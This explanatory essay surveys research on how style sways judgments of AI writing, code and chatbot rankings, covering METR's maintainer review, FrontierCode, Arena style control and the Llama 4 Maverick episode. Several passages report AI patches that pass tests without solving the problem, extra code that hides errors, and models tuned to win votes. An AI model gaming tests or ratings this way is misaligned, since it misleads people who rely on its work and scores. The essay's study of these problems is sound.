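Chatbots seem to acquire much of their recognisable style late in training. Developers first train a base model to continue text of all kinds, then post-train it to give helpful answers. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions. Both were given the same openings from human-written fiction, essays, news, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts, and their continuations were kept to similar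 lengths. Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations but only 9.2% of the base models'.

Detectors may have been trained mainly on chatbot output, which would make them worse at catching base models. But a measure that doesn't use a detector gave the same ordering. The researchers searched a huge collection of older text for passages that matched parts of each continuation word for word. In all five kinds of writing, human continuations had the longest matches on average, followed by base models' and then post-trained models'.

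Anand and colleagues then tried to remove the style from inside the models. As a model writes, each of its layers represents the text so far as a vector, a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these vectors over 25 texts, once for the post-trained model and once for its base model. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, gave a direction v in which post-training had moved the model. While the post-trained model was writing, they subtracted from each vector x the part that pointed in this direction:

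new x = x − (x · v)v

The term x · v measures how far x points along v. In 8 of 11 models, subtracting the direction v lowered the share of text that Pangram flagged by between 73 and 98 percentage points, while subtracting random directions had no comparable effect. In two others, OLMo 3 7B and Tulu 3 8B, the share fell by less than 6 points, so a single direction doesn't always capture the style. The method also requires access to a model's internals and to its base version, which the public does not have for GPT-4o or Claude.

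This is good evidence that post-training creates much of the AI-like style, and it makes it more plausible that fine-tuning GPT-4o on novels partly undid that effect. But a story can escape a detector without being good. Anand and colleagues report that the altered text generally stayed relevant and coherent and became more varied, which is a much lower standard than beating a trained writer.

Post-training favours polished, well-organised answers that raters like. If those raters share the tastes of the general readers in the fiction study, post-training could push models towards prose that trained writers dislike. Crowd voters' taste for length and formatting can affect chatbot rankings in a similar way.

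Post-training may also affect the plots of AI stories. *The AI Fiction Paradox* suggests that safety training and preference training may discourage some kinds of conflict and transgression. It also cites a study in which expert prompting changed the conventions that AI stories used but did not reliably make their plots seem more diverse. Removing every cliché would not fix a timid or familiar plot, which matters more to a story's quality than a stylistic tell does.

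### Tests of newer writing

The three chatbots in the fiction study are far behind the models of late 2026, but newer models still have recognisable styles. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each correctly identified the developer for 98% of short stories, news articles and opinion pieces by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. When explaining their answers, they associated Gemini with clichés and made-up quotes. A recognisable style can be a good one, as with many novelists, so this doesn't show that trained readers would still reject the prose.

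In March 2026, *The New York Times* published a blind quiz in which readers chose between human and AI passages. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that more than 86,000 people took part and that 54% preferred the AI writing, close to the 57% of general readers who chose prompted AI text in their own study. But the quiz was not neutral, because the AI, Claude, chose the human passages before writing its own versions, as the blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) points out. The blogger also thought some human samples were not especially good and one was instantly recognisable.

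The quiz also shows that one reader may see a surface flaw in a line that another considers the best in the text. It told readers that human writing often includes clunky phrases, citing a line from Cormac McCarthy's *Blood Meridian*: "As well ask men what they think of stone." In *hot take problems with ai prose*, a critic on the forum LessWrong called this perhaps the strongest sentence in any of the passages.

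Short passages can't show whether a model can sustain a plot or develop a character over a whole book. According to *The AI Fiction Paradox*, long fiction remains difficult for AI. Preliminary results from its authors' study of complete AI novels indicate that the same model writes markedly different fiction depending on how people access it, prompt it and organise the work.

### Dislike of the text and dislike of its supposed author

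A reader who recognises AI prose may dislike the prose itself or the idea that a machine wrote it. Even in the blind comparison, trained readers could have guessed the source from the clichés. Researchers separate the two reactions by keeping the text the same and changing the stated author.

In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took 30 passages, in English translation, from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which tells the same trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 ways. They had GPT-4 write its own version of each from brief instructions. 556 people and 13 AI models judged which passage in each pair better matched the intended style. Some saw no labels, some saw true ones, and some saw the labels swapped, so that GPT-4's text appeared under Queneau's name.

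| Labels | People who chose GPT-4's text | AI judges that chose GPT-4's text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The passages were identical in all three conditions, so the labels must have caused the differences. Swapping the true labels raised the share of people who chose GPT-4's text by 13.7 percentage points, and the share of AI judges who did by 34.3 points. Some of the effect on people may come from Queneau's fame rather than a bias against AI. The researchers repeated the test with neutral labels, "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and found a similar bias, but only AI models took part in that version.

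These figures give a rough estimate of how much suspicion of AI could have affected the blind comparison of fiction. True labels lowered the AI text's share by 7.5 points compared with no labels. Trained readers chose the prompted AI text 27% of the time, 23 points below an even split. If they had recognised every AI passage and reacted as strongly as Haverals and Martin's participants did, suspicion would explain about a third of that gap. The share could be larger, because writers may object to AI more strongly than most people do. Reduced suspicion, rather than better prose, may also explain some of the improvement after fine-tuning.

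If labels reduced the fine-tuned text's share by the same estimated 7.5 points, it would fall from 58% to about half among trained readers but stay above 60% among general readers. This is only a guess, because nobody in the fiction study saw a label.

In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans tested the effect of AI labels on a much larger scale, running 16 experiments with about 27,000 people between March 2023 and June 2024. All the experiments used text from ChatGPT. Ratings fell by an average of 6.2% when readers learned of AI's involvement, according to a summary from Berg's business school, Michigan Ross (*Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*). The researchers tried describing the AI in more human terms and presenting the work as a collaboration with a person, but nothing reliably reduced the penalty. On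 a rating of 5 out of 7, a 6.2% drop is about 0.3 points, which a single experiment could easily miss. An early version of the paper, *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), reported no meaningful effect.

*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), a more recent experiment, also found no significant penalty for an AI label. Its 254 participants each read one of two very short stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ratings averaged 4.72 out of 7 when the label named a human writer, 4.52 when it named Claude and 4.37 when there was no author line. The 0.2-point gap between the human and AI labels is compatible with anything from a penalty of about 0.6 points to a small benefit. The 6.2% penalty from the larger set of experiments would be about 0.3 points here, so the two results don't contradict each other.

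The labels did change how much work people thought had gone into the story. Readers guessed that the human had spent about 148 minutes on it and the AI 6 minutes, and those who imagined more work tended to enjoy the story more. People with a more positive view of AI were much more willing to recommend the story when it carried Claude's name. An average penalty close to zero can therefore hide opposite reactions. Similarly, *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect* (2024) reports that disclosing AI help lowered the average ratings of essays and stories but often made them more varied.

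Readers also think less of people who use AI to write. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, asked 261 Japanese participants to rate a fictitious author, then told them that AI had written or edited part of the text. Participants then generally rated the author as less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable, with the largest drops for social and personal writing such as letters to friends. Because these ratings concern the author, they are weak evidence of how good readers thought the writing was.

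Some of the trained writers made a similar distinction after learning that they had preferred AI text. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that many had lost confidence in their ability to tell good AI writing from human writing. Some began to value writing less for the quality of the finished text and more for the process and intention behind it.

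## AI code that passes its tests and fails human review

Anyone can check whether code works by running it, which isn't possible with fiction. But the people who maintain a program also have to read and change its code, so they care about more than whether it runs. In a study published in March 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, asked maintainers of three well-known software projects to review AI-written code. They rejected more than half of the code that had passed automated tests.

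### How a test grader works

Outsiders usually contribute to an open-source project through a pull request, a proposed change that shows which lines of code to add and remove. A maintainer, who has authority over the project, reviews the request, then merges it into the project, asks for changes or closes it.

METR took its tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems in Python projects. For each problem, an AI agent gets the code as it stood before the human fix and writes its own change, or patch. An automated grader then runs two sets of tests, and the patch succeeds if every test passes. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass after the change, which catches patches that break something else.

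A test-based grader is quick and consistent, but it checks only the behaviour that its tests cover. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, point out that a fixed test may also reject a sound solution because a function has an unexpected name or an error message has different wording. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said it dropped the benchmark because some tests were flawed and because material from the benchmark had leaked into models' training data.

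### What four maintainers accepted

METR recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and one each from Sphinx, a documentation tool, and pytest, a testing tool. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing who or what had written them. The tests had passed 265 of these patches. METR included the 31 that had failed to see whether good patches were failing the tests. That seems to have been rare, since it happened on only one of the 27 problems those patches covered.

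Some conditions favoured the AI. METR deleted stray debugging files from the AI's patches and told the maintainers not to demand new tests. But each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after review.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers, all of which the projects had merged years before. They accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers evidently disagree about good code, so some of the AI patches they rejected might have got through with a different reviewer. METR therefore divided the AI's results by the human ones:

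adjusted rate = share of AI patches accepted ÷ 0.68

A model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

On average, the models' test scores were 34.9 percentage points above the maintainers' acceptance rate and 24.2 points above the adjusted rate. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the problems and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or about 33% after adjustment.

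The adjustment is rough because METR's margins of error leave out the uncertainty in the 68%. That figure comes from only 47 human patches, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. The adjusted gap would then be between about 16 and 29 points, which is large even at the lower end.

Most of the rejections look like more than quibbles over small details. METR also asked the maintainers how close each patch was to being ready to merge. When METR counted every patch that was more than 80% ready as accepted, the unadjusted gap between the tests and the maintainers was still 23.8 points. Roughly 11 of the original 35 points therefore came from patches that were nearly ready, and 24 from patches that needed more work.

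### Poor code and broken code

Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. "Code quality" covered patches that were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The more serious reasons were that a patch broke other code or didn't properly fix the problem, faults that the tests had missed.

The mix of reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet overall, but maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests without solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 barely improved on 3.7 Sonnet's acceptance rate. It mostly progressed on problems where 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, writing code that worked but was of poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality.

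GPT-5 wrote much lower-quality code than Anthropic's models but passed the tests on about as many problems (61, compared with 60 for Opus 4 and 63 for Sonnet 4.5).

When a patch passes its tests but doesn't fix the problem, the test result overestimates the model. When reviewers object only to the patch's quality, it is less clear that the model lacks an ability. METR warns against treating its results as a fixed limit on capability, and thinks better prompting and other elicitation could probably solve many of the quality problems. Its narrower claim is that people who read a test score as the share of real problems an agent can solve will overestimate how useful the agent is without that help.

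METR also found that models' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly by the maintainers' standard than by the tests. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release.

### Newer models and stricter criteria

The five models in METR's study are now old. The closest thing to a repeat with newer models is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. They divided their requirements into blockers, which a patch must meet to be merged, and lesser matters such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and other patches earn points for each requirement they meet. An AI model judges code quality using the maintainers'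 criteria. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an attempt also scores zero if the agent used the internet unfairly, for example by looking up a solution.

In June 2026, Lu and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.8, the best model they tested, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. The October version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), has larger tasks and more blockers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on it, GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%, and Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 17.7%. Since no patch can score more than 100%, Opus 5.5 must have cleared every blocker in at least 45.5% of its attempts.

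These scores can't be compared with METR's because Cognition chose hard tasks and doesn't report how human developers would score. Its standard may also be stricter than the one projects apply in practice. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the code the project merged, partly because Cognition's checks kept finding subtle flaws in the merged code.

Many of the blockers concern function rather than style, so a low score indicates more than untidy code. For example, if the task describes a bug in one part of the program, the agent should notice the same bug elsewhere and fix that too.

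The newest models also fell short on a broader test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees.

### Whether untidy code is a surface flaw

The best argument that code quality is part of the job is that poor code causes trouble later. One FrontierCode task asks for a function called LOG_WARNING that prints warnings to the program's error output, and tells the agent to use it for every warning. In a warning several lines long, Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and sent the other lines to the error output directly. The maintainer made this a blocker. The user sees the same text for now, but if a programmer later changes LOG_WARNING to send warnings to a file, only the first line will go there, and the rest will still appear on the screen.

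Duplicated code carries a similar risk, because a programmer may fix a bug in one copy and not know about the other. It is harder to say how often AI code causes such problems. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) points out that the usual benchmarks don't follow code after a project accepts it.

A first draft that is too long doesn't show that a programmer can't fix bugs. New human contributors also break a project's conventions, and they usually correct the problem after a reviewer comments. METR's agents never got such a comment.

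Patch length is also a misleading sign. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, examined 7,660 successful patches by 18 recent models. On SWE-bench Verified, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer. But 61% of the extra edits were tests and 13% were documentation, which a reviewer may well want. When the researchers planted small bugs in the patched code, the agents' new tests caught 68% of them, compared with 46% for the projects' existing tests in the same files.

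Goel and colleagues removed one block of code at a time, reran the benchmark's tests, and counted the block as unneeded if they still passed. By this measure, 11% of the agents' code was unneeded, slightly less than the developers' 14%. A second check found a larger share of unneeded code for the agents than for the developers, but it also counted code as needed if it had the same effect as the developer's patch, which favours the developers. On DeepSWE, a second benchmark with longer tasks, agents and developers were about equal, though most of the agents' extra edits there were code.

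Unneeded code was also a poor guide to a model's ability, and a reviewer who took it as a sign of a weak model would often have been wrong. On SWE-bench Verified, the amount of unneeded code was almost unrelated to how many problems a model solved. On DeepSWE, models that solved more problems tended to leave more unneeded code (the correlation between solving problems and writing only necessary code was −0.59), possibly because they solved harder problems that take more code.

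The extra code can still be harmful. Goel and colleagues probed the unneeded blocks and found that 89% changed what the program did, for example by hiding an error on an unusual input.

Unneeded code is also harder to remove than METR's remarks suggest. Goel and colleagues cite earlier work in which telling agents to keep their changes small barely helped. When they asked agents to check their own patches, the agents found 36% of the unneeded code, but about a third of what they flagged was code the fix required. An automatic method that removed code and reran the available tests found 67% of the unneeded code, but more than half of what it removed was needed, and 11% of the trimmed patches no longer solved the problem. These results are only about unneeded code, and agents may respond better to comments about naming or layout.

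Bloat and ignored conventions are therefore weak evidence about whether a model can find and fix a bug. A team can treat them as surface flaws if it reviews every patch and sends it back with comments, though this takes reviewers' time. They are more than surface flaws for a team that hopes to merge an agent's work unread, because they go into the product.

### What reviewers want from AI code

METR's maintainers didn't know which patches came from AI, but reviewers often know or suspect that a patch did. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries how they review pull requests by people and by AI. Nearly half had reviewed more than 40 AI pull requests.

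| Reviewers' answers | Human pull requests | AI pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Have high or very high initial trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Usually approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Usually approve once they can reason through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would block a change if part of it was probably fine but they had no time to verify it | 19.4% | 43.9% |
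| Would stop reviewing if it was unclear who was responsible for the code | 14.6% | 29.3% |

These reviewers give little weight to passing tests. When checking complicated logic, 53% said they sometimes trust a human author's reasoning, but only 15% said they trust AI output because the tests pass. The two options were worded differently, so the figures are only loosely comparable.

The survey may exaggerate the contrast. Each question about human work appeared on the same page as the matching question about AI, and the human version always came first. Rahman and colleagues warn that this order, and the obvious comparison, may have affected the answers. They don't say in which direction, but people who have just described how they treat human code may feel they should answer differently for AI.

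Even so, 35% of respondents trusted AI code at least as much as human code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, found that respondents wanted a limited change, evidence that it worked and a person who would answer for it. They did not treat AI authorship by itself as a reason to reject a change.

Reviewers who trust AI code less may not be underestimating it. METR's maintainers, who saw the code without an AI label, also rejected a great deal of AI code that had passed its tests, so reviewers have good reason to want more than a passing result. Among survey respondents who found AI code harder to approve, the most common complaint was that it missed the context of the project, which automated tests are unlikely to detect. The survey didn't measure the quality of the code these reviewers had in mind, so it can't show whether they are too suspicious.

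### Pull requests labelled as slop

Some maintainers reject AI contributions with hardly any review. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular open-source projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop", a term for worthless content that AI produces in bulk. It found 1,786 across 76 projects, with the monthly number rising from 62 in January 2026 to 335 in July. The projects merged only 11 of the 1,786, and half of the rejected ones were closed within about six hours.

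Many of the stated reasons were about substance. Maintainers thought 122 of the changes made no sense, 92 were pointless and 64 didn't fix the problem. Another 141 broke the project's rules on AI. But in 117 cases, about 7% of the total, the maintainer's only reason was that the pull request looked AI-made. These maintainers were judging by stylistic signs, and Raskin and colleagues did not check whether AI had written the code or whether the code worked.

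In a further 439 cases, about a quarter, the maintainer gave no reason. (The paper's abstract puts this at "most" of the pull requests, which doesn't match the paper's own count.) Some of these maintainers may also have judged by appearance, while others may have had good reasons that they didn't write down.

The study can't show how often maintainers reject good AI work because of how it looks, since it includes only pull requests that someone had already marked as slop, and 42% of those came from two projects. Only 14% of the contributors disclosed at the start that they had used AI, so maintainers who wanted to know often had little evidence besides the style.

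Rejecting on sight any pull request that looks AI-generated can be a sensible way to handle a long queue if most recent ones were useless, but it would be a bad way to estimate what AI can do. People who send strangers unchecked AI code are probably not prompting the model well either, so a maintainer who sees AI mainly through their pull requests sees it close to its worst.

### Friendly comments on repetitive code

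Reviewers were not harder on AI in every study. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents repeated a project's existing logic more than people did, yet reviewers' comments on AI pull requests were no more hostile than their comments on human ones.

To measure repetition, they used a model that represents each function as a list of numbers, so that functions that do similar things get similar lists even if their wording differs. They compared every new function in a pull request with every function already in the project and kept the highest similarity:

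redundancy score = highest similarity between any new function and any existing one

In 617 pull requests to a single project, crewAI, the average score was 0.287 for AI agents and 0.153 for people. The score measures how closely the new code resembles the old, not how often agents copy code. Averages this low suggest that many pull requests scored close to zero, perhaps because they added no new functions. If so, part of the gap could come from agents writing new functions more often.

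The researchers then used a second program to classify the emotions in reviewers' comments. Comments on AI pull requests were more often neutral, joyful or sad, while those on human pull requests contained more anger, disgust, fear and surprise.

Huang and colleagues suspect that AI code looks so plausible that reviewers check it less carefully and miss the repetition. That would be a case of good surface hiding poor substance, but their data don't establish it. The comments came from a much wider set of 3,858 pull requests, and the researchers didn't check whether reviewers were friendly about the repetitive ones. The program that rated the comments' tone was trained on general English and may misread technical discussion. A reviewer can also be polite and still refuse to merge, or see no point in getting angry at a machine. In an analysis by Zhong and colleagues that Rahman and colleagues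 cite, AI code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human code, which doesn't suggest that reviewers were less careful with it.

Unlike the label experiments with fiction, these studies of real projects cannot separate reactions to the code from reactions to its supposed author. Rahman and colleagues summarise three similar experiments with code, with mixed results. In one, 37 students accepted slightly fewer changes when the label named a machine as the author. In another, 28 participants checked code more carefully in some ways and repaired it better when they knew AI had written it. In the largest, by Singh and colleagues, 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision. The label made no clear difference to their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

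## Length and formatting in chatbot rankings and translation scores

The best-known public ranking of chatbots combines millions of quick votes, many from people who can't check the answers they are comparing. Longer and more heavily formatted answers tend to win those votes, so models that write that way can rank higher than their capability warrants, and plainer ones lower. In machine translation, extra text has instead lowered models' scores.

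### From votes to a ranking

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became a company, LMArena, and is now called Arena. Visitors type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after that don't count towards the ranking.

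A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for turning paired comparisons into a ranking. It gives each chatbot a strength, β (beta), and calculates the chance that chatbot A beats chatbot B from the difference between their strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(βA − βB))

Here e is the constant 2.718, to three decimal places. If two models have equal strengths, each has a 50% chance of winning. Software searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at the same odds, the formula gives A odds of 4 to 1 against C, even if A and C have never been compared directly.

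Arena publishes the strengths on a scale like chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. A small lead therefore gives a model only a slight advantage in a single contest. In late 2026, a Google model led Arena's text ranking without style control with 1526 points, and an OpenAI model ranked 30th with 1472. With that 54-point gap, the Google model would beat the OpenAI model about 58% of the time.

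### Adding style to the formula

In August 2024, LMSYS, the Berkeley group that then ran the ranking, tried to explain why the small GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced style control, a statistical adjustment that adds visible differences between the two answers to the formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(βA − βB + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

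The first difference, z₁, is in length, which LMSYS counts in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. The other three are in the numbers of lists, headings and bold passages. Each γ (gamma) is a weight that reflects how strongly its feature sways voters. LMSYS compares each difference with the total for both answers:

z = normalised value of (amount in A − amount in B) ÷ (amount in A + amount in B)

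An extra 20 tokens therefore matters much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, where the fraction is 0.33, than between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, where it is 0.02.

The software estimates the strengths and the weights together. The same two chatbots are compared many times, sometimes with answers of similar length and sometimes not. If chatbots generally win more often when their answers are longer, that part of their success is counted in γ₁ and not in β. The adjusted ranking uses only β, so it estimates how often each chatbot would win if both answers had the same length and formatting. A chatbot that writes long answers keeps its rank if it also wins against answers that are just as long.

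LMSYS estimated the weight for length at 0.249. The post doesn't define "normalised", but the word usually means that one unit is one standard deviation. Suppose this unit is the gap between a 600-token answer and a 400-token one. If chatbots A and B are equally strong and use the same formatting, but A writes the longer answer, A's odds of winning rise from 1 to e^0.249, or 1.28, which is a 56% chance. If A would win 60% of the time at equal length, it would win 66% of the time with the longer answer and 54% with the shorter one.

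That advantage is worth about 43 points on Arena's scale. In late 2026, 54 points separated first place from 30th. A chatbot that was consistently one unit wordier than its opponents would gain nearly that much if voters still liked length as much as they did in 2024.

The weights for formatting were much smaller, at 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. A one-unit increase in any of these would raise an even chance to less than 51%. But when LMSYS left length out of the formula, the weight for lists rose to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so this higher weight included part of the effect of length.

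The same thing can happen with anything else the formula leaves out. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer longer and can also make it more accurate. If voters reward the accuracy, the formula may attribute their votes to length, and the adjusted ranking will then underestimate models that show their reasoning. Researchers would have to vary length at random while keeping the content the same to separate the effects of length and accuracy. LMSYS said it hoped to run such trials.

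### Which models rose and fell

The next table gives places in the overall ranking of August 2024. Models share a place when the votes can't separate them.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
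| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Without the adjustment, voters seemed to rate GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, as highly as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the adjustment put the two seven places apart. The shifts were larger on a set of harder requests, where GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first. With both controls, Llama 3.1 405B stayed 6th overall and rose only from 4th to 3rd on the harder requests, although LMSYS also lists it among the models that rose substantially.

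LMSYS calls length the dominant factor. Length does have the largest weight, but it does not have the largest effect on every model's rank. Controlling for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus up two places, while controlling for formatting alone moved it up eight. A feature with a small weight can still change a model's rank substantially if the model uses it far more or far less than its rivals.

A second ranking, based on different users, also shows a preference for length. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes blind comparisons that users made during ordinary chatbot conversations. Answers 2,000 tokens longer than their rivals won 67% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens shorter won 20% of the time. These figures are not adjusted for model quality, so longer answers may have won partly because better models wrote them. When Scale AI controlled for length, Gemini 2.5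 Pro fell from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth.

Scale AI also found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often answered in plain text without headings or lists. Controlling for formatting moved o3 from ninth place to fifth. Scale AI tested the models' default output, although it could have asked them to use formatting. If asking works, o3's low rank was partly due to a surface flaw that one line of prompting would fix.

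Users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they may take a delay as a sign of careful thought, though slower answers may also have some other quality that users like. The ranking adjusts for loading time, which lowers the rank of models that "think" before answering, perhaps unfairly. Claude's thinking versions beat its ordinary versions on difficult requests, so at least some of the extra time improved the answers.

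### Tone and emojis

In 2025, Arena extended the adjustment to an answer's tone and number of emojis. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted each answer's tone into one of five categories, from very negative to very positive. With these adjustments, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

Voters favoured very positive answers, which beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost on average to every tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat them 54% of the time. Arena thinks this last result comes from users who made requests such as "Roast me" and got a good insult. If so, the tone was part of the request, and a formula that subtracts its effect also subtracts some of the chatbot's success at the task.

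As with length, these results come from existing Arena votes, not from an experiment. A chatbot that has solved a problem may well sound more cheerful than one that has to explain why it can't. The formula may then count votes that people cast for the solution as an effect of cheerfulness.

### How Arena treats style now

Arena calculates its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, according to its public dataset description. It appears to apply the control to text by default. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the search ranking returned to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. This difference is a good reason to doubt that a single set of weights suits every kind of request.

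Arena found in 2026 that when it turned an ordinary chat into a comparison, voters favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. In May, Arena added a term to the formula to correct for each bias. LMArena had already published the code behind its rankings, so other people can add their own features and see which models change rank.

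### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and advertised its high place on LMArena. The version that ranked second was an "experimental chat version", not the one Meta had released. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version fell to fifth when style control was applied. When LMArena added the released version, it ranked 32nd.

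LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, including the answers and votes. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* describes the experimental version's answers as longer and more engaging than the released version's, with many emojis that the released version lacked. Willison's *25 posts tagged “chatbot-arena”* quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made clear that this was a custom model optimised for human preference. It also quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who said a few weeks later that it had been relatively easy to tune a version that could be "way at the top", and that the released version had no such tuning.

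The episode shows that a company can rank very high by tuning a model for voters, and that the model users then download may be quite different. It is much weaker evidence of how much style alone can raise a model's rank, because the two versions were different models. Style control moved the experimental version by only three places. The rest of the gap to 32nd place could reflect things the control didn't cover at the time, such as tone and emojis, or real differences in the content of the answers. To find out, researchers would have to give both versions the same tests with checkable answers, or have the released version imitate the other's style.

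The 32nd place doesn't prove that the released model was weak, either. On an index of seven standard tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, Maverick scored above Claude 3.7 Sonnet and just below GPT-4o. But on a test of understanding long stories, it got only 28% right on texts of 120,000 tokens, compared with 91% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Decoder also notes that the gaps between neighbouring models on LMArena were often marginal, and that some older models ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

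Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private models that Meta tested on the site in the month before the Llama 4 release in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best score gains from luck as well as skill. If 27 equally good versions have scores with a typical random error of 5 points, the highest-scoring one will score about 10 points too high on average. If the versions also differ in how well they suit voters, the company learns which style wins.

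Singh and colleagues also tested how much training on data from the site would help a model. When they increased the share of this data in its training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built from the site's requests rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which competes with Meta and had submitted its own models.

Arena has since tightened its rules. Under its policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, in force since April 2026, a company that wants a score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the models differ, Arena removes the score. Companies may still test several versions anonymously, but Arena marks a score from such tests as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. These rules address switched models and lucky scores, but a company can still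 release a model that it has tuned to please voters.

### Raters who forgive factual errors

*Style Over Substance*, a 2023 paper, helps explain why tuning for voters can work. Minghao Wu and Alham Fikri Aji had a model write answers with deliberate flaws, then asked people and AI models to compare them. The judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Anyone can quickly see that an answer is short or ungrammatical, but spotting a factual error requires knowing the facts or looking them up.

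Wu and Aji suggested scoring accuracy separately from language and helpfulness. Doing so made the AI judges noticeably better at catching factual errors but did not significantly improve the crowd workers' ratings, since a separate accuracy score can't help people who don't know the answer.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, also from 2023, Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo varied how assertive the answers sounded. Raters undercounted the factual errors in assertive answers, so wording affected their error counts as well as their overall preferences. (Length can likewise raise readers' confidence in a single answer they can't check.) The researchers also found early signs that training on human ratings makes models more assertive, which would pass the raters' bias on to the models.

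### What sways AI judges

AI models now do much of this rating, both to rank other models and to train them. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether surface changes affect these ratings. They changed only the presentation of answers to 4,500 questions, for example by adding a few explanatory phrases or a note about what earlier reviewers had thought. Seven AI judges then scored the original and altered answers from 1 to 10.

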